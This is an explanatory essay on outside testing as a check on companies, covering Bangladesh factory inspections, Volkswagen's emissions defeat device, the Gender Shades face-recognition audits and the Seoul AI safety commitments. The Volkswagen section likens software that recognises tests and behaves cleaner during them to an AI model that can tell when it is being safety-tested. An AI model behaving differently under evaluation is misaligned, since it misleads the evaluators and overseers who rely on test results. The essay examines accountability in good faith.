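Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It started with 43 brands from 13 countries and had 220 by July 2015.

Unlike a code of conduct, the Accord was a contract. A brand that signed had to make its suppliers accept inspections, ensure they could afford repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to arbitration. One supplier quoted on the Accord's website says that the Accord paid 75 percent of the cost of its fire detection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest (International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*). The Accord presumably chose its most satisfied suppliers to quote, but the example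 shows how repairs could be funded.

The Accord had its own engineers inspect the buildings, instead of auditors hired by each factory. It published their reports and repair plans under each factory's name, and still does, so anyone can check a factory's progress. One listed factory has 2,500 workers and a repair rate of 0 percent. Workers can also complain confidentially, and have filed more than 4,000 complaints about health and safety.

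By September 30, 2026, the program covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers and had carried out 76,804 inspections, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

Under this system, a repair that a factory reports counts as "pending verification" until an engineer has inspected it, as RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC Monthly Report June 2025* (2025) explains. The council, which took over the inspections in 2020, publishes the numbers of both pending and verified repairs. The table uses figures for June 30, 2026, from the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

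| Type of hazard | Fixed, according to factories | Fixed, according to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 88% | 81% |
| Electrical | 95% | 92% |
| Exits and escape routes | 89% | 75% |
| Building structure | 78% | 74% |
| Boilers | 73% | 13% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 66% | 55% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 63% | 52% |

Some repairs are still waiting for an inspection, so the difference between the columns doesn't mean that factories are lying. This probably explains most of the difference for boilers, where regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025. But a brand that relied on the factories' own reports would think that nearly nine in ten problems with exits were solved, when engineers have confirmed three in four.

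Engineers had recorded 156,325 hazards, so the 19 percent without a confirmed repair is about 30,000. Some are new, since inspectors keep finding problems and new factories keep joining. Even so, it is disappointing that barely half of the problems with fire alarms and sprinklers are fixed more than thirteen years after Rana Plaza. Repairs to these systems may lag behind repairs to wiring because the systems are expensive.

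In April 2023, the RMG Sustainability Council reported 91 percent progress on the hazards found in first inspections (*Safety Remediation Progress*, 2023). Today's figure is lower, but the council changed its method in January 2026, so the drop doesn't mean that factories have become more dangerous. The number of factories that had fixed everything from their first inspection rose from 515 in April 2023 to 746 in June 2025.

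Nobody assigned factories to the Accord at random, so there is no Gujarat-style estimate of how many lives it has saved. Still, the repairs made tens of thousands of exits and electrical systems safer, and they very likely saved some lives. But many workplaces remain outside the program. In October 2025, at least 16 people died in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka where exits were locked. The International Accord said that, to its knowledge, neither business was covered, in an earlier statement that appears alongside its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* counts another 800 to 1,000 factories that belonged to neither of the main owners' associations and that none of the country's three inspection programs had reached.

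### Who should control the inspections?

Factory owners complained that foreign brands demanded costly repairs while still pushing for low prices. The complaint was fair, because the brands had helped create the problem by buying where production was cheapest. The government also disliked having a foreign organisation do the work of a national inspectorate. Owners challenged the Accord in court, and for a time it looked as if its office in Bangladesh would have to close.

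The dispute ended in a compromise. On June 1, 2020, the Accord's office handed its staff and inspections to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that owners, brands and unions run together. Unions objected that the council, unlike the Accord, couldn't legally compel owners to make repairs. The Daily Star later reported that more than 70 factories still hadn't completed half of their repairs. The council and industry insiders blamed the pandemic for most of the delay.

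Giving owners a say in the inspections brings back some of the conflict of interest that the Accord had removed. But the council's reports are still public, and its published figures are unflattering to the owners. The brands also remain bound by contract. Campaigners fought to keep that legal liability when the agreement was about to expire in 2021, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021) reports that the replacement preserved it for another 26 months.

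Brands and unions renewed the agreement again in 2023 as the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. By September 2026 it had a record 300 brands, which buy about $26 billion worth of goods a year from the two countries. The government also does its own inspections. In July 2026, its inspectors halted production at three garment factories because of concerns about the buildings, according to *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns* (Singsit, 2026).

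The International Accord renews automatically for another three years, but the separate agreement for Bangladesh runs only until December 31, 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. The unions want it to cover more factories and more kinds of complaint, but IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, has warned that brands might treat the talks "as an opportunity to water it down". A plan to let workers complain about wages and overtime as well as safety was due to reach every factory in May 2026 but was on hold by February.

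## Volkswagen and the cars that recognised emissions tests

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold Americans about half a million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down in normal driving. A former worker at the Karachi clothing factory described a similar trick, saying the fire extinguishers went up only on the days auditors came.

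The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and help form smog. Regulators measured them in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software recognised the test from clues such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during the test.

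Running the emissions controls at full strength all the time would have had drawbacks for Volkswagen. Some of its cars caught NOx in a trap that burns extra fuel to clean itself, and others sprayed the exhaust with a urea solution that owners have to refill. Volkswagen's engineers also suspected that too much time in the clean mode was wearing out parts. Meanwhile, the company advertised the cars as "eco-conscious", according to a buyers' lawsuit, the *Volkswagen Emissions Complaint*.

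Buyers could see that a car was economical and quick, but not how much NOx it emitted. Inspectors measured NOx accurately, but the software switched the car to a cleaner mode during the test, so the results didn't show what it emitted on the road. Testing older cars didn't help, because regulators put them on rollers too, and the software switched modes again. A safety evaluation has the same weakness if an AI model can recognise that it is being tested.

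### Years of warnings in Europe

Environmental groups had long complained that European diesels passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the road. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental and consumer group, says it was accusing carmakers of manipulation as early as 2007. Transport & Environment, a Brussels-based federation of green groups, published regular reports from 2013 on a similar gap between laboratory and road fuel consumption.

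There was plenty of evidence that diesel cars emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) recount in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the European Commission's own research centre had driven diesel cars on the road and found average NOx emissions four to seven times the limits. The cars met three successive generations of standards, so tighter laboratory limits had not reduced emissions on the road to the same degree.

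In October 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, published road data from 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 kilometers. ICCT (2014) called it the most comprehensive report so far on the newest diesels. On average the cars emitted about seven times the European limit. Most of the European data came from members of the European Commission's working group on road testing, so people helping to write the rules already had the numbers. On September 14, 2015, four days before the Volkswagen scandal broke, Transport & Environment reported that only about one in ten new diesels met the limit on the road.

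These warnings changed little. The limit applied only to the laboratory test, so a bad result on the road didn't prove that a carmaker had broken the law, and companies could blame hills, cold weather or traffic. European law did ban "defeat devices", software or hardware that weakens pollution controls outside the test. But it allowed exceptions to protect the engine, and nobody could identify such a device from the exhaust alone. National authorities approved the cars, and the German authorities had an obvious reason to avoid confronting the country's most important industry. The working group had started in 2011, yet European governments didn't agree on a road test until May 2015, and they postponed setting its emissions limit.

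### Three diesels on California roads

ICCT also wanted to test diesels in the United States, where the NOx limit was about half the latest European one. Its officials told Reuters, in *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*, that they expected cars sold there to be cleaner. Good American results would have shown European regulators that carmakers could make cleaner diesels.

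ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University. They proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). They rented two cars and borrowed a third from a private owner, then checked all three for faults before testing their emissions. The published report called them only Vehicles A, B and C, but they were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

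The team carried a portable laboratory in each car to analyze the exhaust as they drove. The instruments, gas bottles, driver and passenger added more than 300 kilograms. Each car covered the same five routes, which included a Los Angeles highway, city streets in San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 meters. The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometers in all.

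The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory. The table gives NOx as a multiple of the American limit, calculated from Thompson and colleagues' report.

| Car | In CARB's laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory test | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

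For each kilometer on the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it had in the laboratory.

Innocent explanations did not explain the high emissions well. Cold engines pollute more, but the team had warmed the cars up before the road tests. Faulty instruments were unlikely, because the engineers had compared the portable equipment with CARB's. The Jetta emitted up to 90 percent more NOx while cleaning its soot filter, but that increase was far too small to explain the results. Hills did matter, since the Passat met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on but averaged six times the limit over the Seattle trip. However, the BMW had driven the same city streets and highway without similarly high emissions.

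Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalizing from three cars. They had measured exhaust emissions and knew nothing about the software. No American rule required passenger cars to pass a road test, although heavy trucks had to meet emissions limits in use.

Serendipity also "played a major role," according to slides from West Virginia University (2019). If the team had happened to rent three BMWs, its report might well have been reassuring.

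### The regulators' sixteen months

The report came out in May 2014 and attracted little public attention. CARB and EPA began investigating, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. CARB tested updated cars and found only a small improvement. Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement that updates to cars already on the road had made the software better at distinguishing a test from normal driving.

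CARB then widened its testing, and none of the company's explanations fit the results. Regulators also had stronger leverage than the evidence, because a carmaker needs an EPA certificate to sell a car in the United States. EPA and CARB made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told CARB that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3.

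The road test provided the evidence, and regulators forced Volkswagen to confess before the public knew about the cheating, so public anger played no part in either. In terms of the concession rule, Volkswagen was almost certain to lose its American diesel business if it kept stalling, a more definite threat than any boycott has ever posed to a company.

Regulators might have taken years to notice the problem without the road test, because the cars kept passing in the regulators' own laboratory. But the road test probably wouldn't have been enough without the regulators. ICCT's European data covered more cars and also showed a large gap between laboratory and road results, yet no European authority got a confession from anyone.

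### When the public found out

Public pressure began to matter on September 18, 2015, when EPA and CARB announced the violation. In a press release published by CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the agencies accused the company of fitting about 482,000 cars in the United States with the software and said they emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the next two trading days. On September 22 the company said that up to 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned the next day.

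People had heard for years that diesels polluted more on the road than in tests, and most had ignored it. "Volkswagen cheated" was much easier to understand than a gap between two kinds of measurement, and it identified who was responsible. Two government agencies made the accusation and Volkswagen admitted it, so the company could no longer dispute it.

The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart also lost about 105,000 sales in the United States because of the scandal, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers had stopped wanting diesels altogether, while others had left Volkswagen and might have bought a BMW instead. The researchers tried to separate these effects with a model of how people choose cars, and concluded that most of the loss came from damage to the shared reputation of German carmakers. The exact number depends on the model, because nobody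 can observe how many cars those companies would otherwise have sold. Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, also faced American claims over its own diesels, and agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle them.

This gives honest companies a reason to want outsiders to test their competitors, but also a reason to hope that no one investigates.

### Fines in America, trials in Germany

CARB rejected Volkswagen's first plan to fix the cars in January 2016. That June the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on the American cars with 2.0-liter engines, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* (2017). That comes to about $30,000 a car. Much of the money went to buying cars back and compensating owners. Volkswagen's commitments also included $2 billion over ten years for electric car charging and similar projects (Volkswagen, 2017).

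In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. By then the case covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, because regulators had also found a defeat device in larger engines. Knauth (2026) reports in *VW-Dieselskandal* that the scandal cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion in the United States.

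It is hard to know how much public anger added to that sum. The anger probably made it harder for officials to settle cheaply, but American law already allowed officials to fine Volkswagen up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars.

The size of the bill also suggests how safe the cheating must have seemed. Suppose honest pollution controls would have added $1,000 to the cost of each car (an invented number), or $590 million in total. If exposure would cost $20 billion, cheating saves money on average only when the chance of exposure is below about 3 percent. The people responsible either thought discovery was very unlikely or badly underestimated what it would cost.

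Prosecutors have found individuals harder to prosecute than the company. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, including James Liang, an engineer who had helped make the software work. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and employees of fraud in 2025, after a trial of almost four years. It sentenced two to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences, but the convictions are under appeal.

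Winterkorn denied any criminal responsibility when his trial opened in September 2024. The court halted the trial after a few days because he had an accident, and it has since provisionally dropped the case because he is unfit to stand trial. The last major fraud trial began on November 24, 2026, against six more former managers and employees, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors say that the defendants knew about the software and failed to stop the company from making and selling more than nine million cars with it. The court has scheduled over 150 hearing days until December 2028. The first trial attracted reporters from around the world, but Knauth notes that public interest faded long ago.

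### Road tests become law

American regulators changed how they tested cars within a week. On September 25, 2015, EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably meet on the road. It didn't publish the new tests in advance, so engineers couldn't write software to recognise them. CARB also told manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests on diesels.

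The EU needed the change more than the United States did. ICCT (2017) summarized a study in *Nature* which found that diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles emitted 2.3 times the NOx limits on average across 11 major markets. CCAC's *New study quantifies global health environmental impacts* reports that the study attributed 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 to excess diesel NOx. Light vehicles caused about six in ten of those deaths, but only about 100 deaths in the United States, where few people drive diesel cars. These estimates cover every manufacturer's vehicles, and Volkswagen's software did not cause most of the excess.

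In October 2015, five weeks after the scandal broke, European governments agreed on binding limits for the road test they had adopted in May. New models had to pass it from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2019. The test uses portable instruments like the ones the West Virginia team had used in California.

Carmakers still won generous terms. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which raised the limit from 80 milligrams per kilometer to 168. That was far more than measurement error could justify, though the industry argued correctly that portable instruments are less precise and that road conditions vary. The EU has since reduced the allowance, and diesels approved under the new rules are much cleaner on the road than earlier ones.

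The scandal wasn't the only cause of this, because the working group had spent years on the test and governments had already adopted its basic procedure. Public anger most likely made it much harder to postpone the limits again, but it didn't stop governments from loosening them for their carmakers.

Deutsche Umwelthilfe kept pursuing the older cars in court. Germany's vehicle authority had approved a software update for Volkswagen's diesels that still weakened the pollution controls in cold weather. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that environmental groups can challenge such approvals, so Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which had long relied on publicizing bad results, can now ask a judge to overturn them.

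## Outside tests of face recognition, and what companies changed

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face software couldn't detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Anyone can notice one failure like that, but a few photos aren't enough to tell how often the software fails for other people. The companies selling it didn't publish error rates, so the extent of the failures stayed hidden.

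Face recognition was much easier to test than diesel cars on the road, because several companies offered their face software over the internet. An outsider could send in photographs and compare the software's answers with the correct ones.

Facial analysis software describes a face, for example by guessing the person's sex or whether they are smiling, while facial recognition software compares faces to work out who someone is, which is what police usually want. The best-known outside test measured facial analysis, and Amazon later emphasized the difference between the two.

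### The Gender Shades study

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well three commercial systems could tell men from women. They first needed a suitable set of photographs, because existing sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. IJB-A, a set released by the US government, was almost 80 percent lighter-skinned.

The researchers built a new set of photos from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. The researchers labeled each politician as a man or a woman using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker".

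In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table shows the percentage of people whose sex each system got wrong.

| System | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
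| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 12.1 |

Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women is a very poor result. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of Congress that the worst error rate for women with the darkest skin was 47 percent.

An average can hide such a result if the test includes few people from the worst group. IJB-A consisted of 59.4 percent lighter-skinned men, 20.2 percent lighter-skinned women, 16.0 percent darker-skinned men and 4.4 percent darker-skinned women. If IBM's software had made errors at the same rates on those photographs, its average error would have been 5.1 percent (0.594 × 0.3 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.044 × 34.7), and IBM could have truthfully advertised 95 percent accuracy despite an error rate of 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

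Differences in image quality can't fully explain the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the parliament's portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers couldn't tell whether skin color itself caused the errors, or whether the software's training photos had too few women with similar features or hairstyles.

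### What the named companies changed

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, without company names, and gave them several weeks to respond. The New York Times reported the results with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about six months.

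In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon, which sold its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a much smaller firm. The first study hadn't named either company. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
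| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved greatly, most of all on the group that the first study had singled out. Amazon's error rate was close to what IBM's and Megvii's had been before they were named.

We can't tell whether naming companies caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been 31 percent all along, or it might have been 50 percent in 2017, in which case it improved by more percentage points than IBM's without anyone naming Amazon. A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start and chosen at random which to name. The researchers instead chose the first three partly for their importance in the market, and big companies may improve their products faster anyway.

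Other evidence makes it likely that the study had an effect. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they released their new versions. An IBM scientist described a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini that had informed the company's new database of a million faces (Insurance Journal, *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath*, 2019). Naming several competitors at once probably helped too, because customers could see which did worst. Megvii said little in English about the study, so its reasons are harder to judge.

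The improvement had drawbacks and limits. IBM took the photographs for its database from Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to help train face software. Software that guesses sex more accurately also doesn't necessarily identify people more accurately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. In tests of whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two different people if those people were Asian or African American than if they were white.

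### Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union

By the time of the follow-up study, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was campaigning to make Amazon stop selling face recognition to the police. The ACLU had run its own test, described in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The group loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Amazon's Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress, using the default settings. The test cost $12.33, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with someone else's arrest photo.

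People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. The software falsely matched roughly one in ten members of color, compared with one in 25 of the other members. The exact ratio means little because there were only about 11 false matches among members of color. But the test showed members of Congress that the software could misidentify them, and some of them demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive.

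After the follow-up study came out in January 2019, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, set out its objections in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, while the concern was about police using facial recognition. It also said they had used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November 2018, and hadn't disclosed their confidence level.

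Amazon reported two tests of its own. The first measured how accurately its software identified the sex of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The second used facial recognition to compare politicians' portraits with a million other photos, and found no false matches at a 99 percent confidence threshold, the level Amazon recommended to police.

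The confidence threshold matters because the software attaches a score to each answer, and a customer can ignore answers with low scores. Suppose the software guesses the sex of 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If the customer accepts only scores above 99 percent, 70 answers might remain, with 2 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 17 percent to about 3 percent, but 30 women get no answer. IBM did something similar when it repeated the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini had reported 16.97 percent, but they counted every answer the software gave, so both numbers could be right. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited the difference as a reason to doubt their work.

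ACLU lawyer Jacob Snow answered a similar complaint about the test on Congress by saying that "changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger". He was more worried about governments tracking protesters and immigrants, which more accurate software would make easier. Amazon also recommended one threshold to police but shipped the software with a lower default, and nothing forced officers to change it.

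Twenty-six researchers also signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that they included Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that the letter disputed Amazon's criticisms of the study and warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer more than they should.

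Buolamwini argued in her testimony that facial analysis needs testing too, because police can misuse it without identifying anyone. She cited an investigation that found IBM had given New York police tools to search video for people by skin tone.

Amazon was right that errors in guessing sex don't show how often Rekognition will match a face to the wrong person. Its complaint about the old version was weaker, because the researchers had tested the version customers were using in August 2018. Amazon's own tests were hard to evaluate because the company gave no error rates for the six ethnic groups, and people in the same ethnic group can have very different skin tones. It also didn't report how many correct matches Rekognition missed at the 99 percent threshold.

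### June 2020

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for almost two years after the ACLU's test, despite objections from employees, investors and civil rights groups. George Floyd's murder on May 25, 2020 set off protests, and within 17 days of the murder, three of the largest technology companies had announced limits on face recognition.

IBM moved first, on June 8, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. In the letter (IBM, 2020), he also opposed the use of any such technology for racial profiling or mass surveillance. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's withdrawal the boldest move yet by a big technology company. But IBM would still support existing customers, according to ASIS International's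 *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

Two days later Amazon banned police from using Rekognition's face recognition for a year, saying it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. On June 11 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell the technology to American police departments. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition* reports that he had no plans to sell it to them until there was a national law.

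The research and the protests led to different changes. Companies had made their software more accurate in 2018, long before the protests. The protests almost certainly determined the timing of the limits on police sales, which came soon after Floyd's murder and after a long refusal by Amazon. Accuracy alone can't explain the limits, because Microsoft promised not to sell to police even after it had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5 percent on the researchers' test.

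Even so, the research and the earlier campaign probably influenced what companies did once the protests began. Both had connected face recognition with racist policing, which made it an obvious product for companies to restrict in response. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that Amazon didn't say why it acted then, so its managers' reasons are unknown. An analyst at the digital rights group Access Now said Amazon's decision came "after years of pressure", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance technology as recently as May 27.

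The promises also cost the companies little. Microsoft gave up only possible future sales, and police contracts were probably a tiny part of Amazon's revenue. Some advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). The ACLU (2020) welcomed the pause but noted that Amazon had taken two years to agree to it.

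### What became of the promises

Amazon extended its one-year ban indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021), but the ban doesn't cover every use of Rekognition. After the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was working with Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the ban covered police departments' use of "face comparison" in criminal investigations. Rekognition has many other features, and the spokesperson said that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI had broken the ban. The public can't easily check this, because it can't see which features an agency uses.

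Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company broke its promise by selling Rekognition's face recognition to police there. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon still sells the software to other customers. People can sign up for face comparison and face search with an ordinary cloud account, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*.

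The promise in IBM's 2020 letter covered only "general purpose" face recognition. In 2023 the company won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, which would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise. A system built for one customer may not be "general purpose", but people who had read the letter as a complete exit from police face recognition had good reason to feel misled.

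In at least one respect, Microsoft went further than it had promised. In 2022 it began withdrawing the features that guessed a person's sex, age and emotions, including the one Gender Shades had tested. In 2024 it barred customers from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition by or for American police departments. Congress has not passed the national law Smith was waiting for.

None of this stopped police from using face recognition, because they could buy it elsewhere. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and sells police a tool for searching them. In January 2020, five months before the companies' announcements, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search with software from another supplier, DataWorks Plus. His lawsuit led to a 2024 settlement that bars the city's police from arresting anyone on the basis of a face recognition match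 alone. Unlike a promise from Amazon, that rule applies whichever company supplies the software.

Immigration agencies have expanded their use of face recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought access to Clearview, and in 2025 its officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security named the app's supplier as NEC, a Japanese company that had made none of the June 2020 promises. The campaign changed what three famous companies would sell, but it seems to have had little effect on how many faces the government scans.

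### Why outsiders could run these tests

The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, their code or their training data to test the systems. They sent in photographs and read the results, much as a software developer would. This could still have broken a company's terms of service, since some restrict what customers may do with a product.

The researchers also had a simple measure, the share of people in each group whose sex the software got wrong. Amazon disputed the confidence threshold, but calling a woman a man was clearly an error. NIST had already tested software that guessed people's sex, so the researchers could follow its methods and add a breakdown by skin type.

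Most importantly, the researchers knew the right answer for each portrait in advance. Their labels recorded how the politicians appeared rather than how they identified, and allowed only two sexes, but they were good enough to show that a system was wrong about a third of the time. Safety evaluations of frontier models rarely have such simple correct answers to check against.

Keeping the set of portraits private also helped, because a company that has the test can tune its product to pass. But the first study gave enough detail for a determined company to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites, so the large improvements by August 2018 might overstate how well the new versions worked on other faces.

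Outsiders find it much harder to test face recognition the way police use it. A police search may involve a blurry camera image, a database of arrest photos and an officer who chooses among the results. American police departments don't have to publish how often their searches go wrong. In Britain, South Wales Police did release figures, and Buolamwini told Congress that 91 percent of the matches over about ten months were false.

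The companies' withdrawals have made some tests impossible. IBM shut down the public service that researchers had used, and Microsoft withdrew its feature for guessing a person's sex, so nobody can repeat Gender Shades on its current software. Clearview agreed in a 2022 settlement with the ACLU not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States. NIST can test algorithms that suppliers submit, but a civil rights group can't simply open a Clearview account and test the software on members of Congress, as the ACLU did with Amazon's for $12.33.

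## Campaigns over missing and weak AI safety reports

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, much as researchers sent photographs to face recognition services. But finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network takes specialists, and sometimes a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The public therefore depends mostly on the developer's own system card. System cards grew out of "model cards", which a team mostly at Google proposed in a 2019 paper. The team included Gebru and Raji, who also tested face recognition.

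### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

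The companies also agreed to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders helped assess the risks. Each company could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets if it judged that the harm from publishing them outweighed the benefit to society.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025. The promise to report on individual models was harder to enforce because it had no deadline. A company that published a report two months after releasing a model could still claim to have kept its promise. The commitments also set no penalties for companies that broke them.

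At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who keeps score

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. In February 2025, just after the deadline, it graded all sixteen original signatories (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

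SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares companies' risk management with the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 its researchers scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent, so SaferAI was asking for many things that no company had promised.

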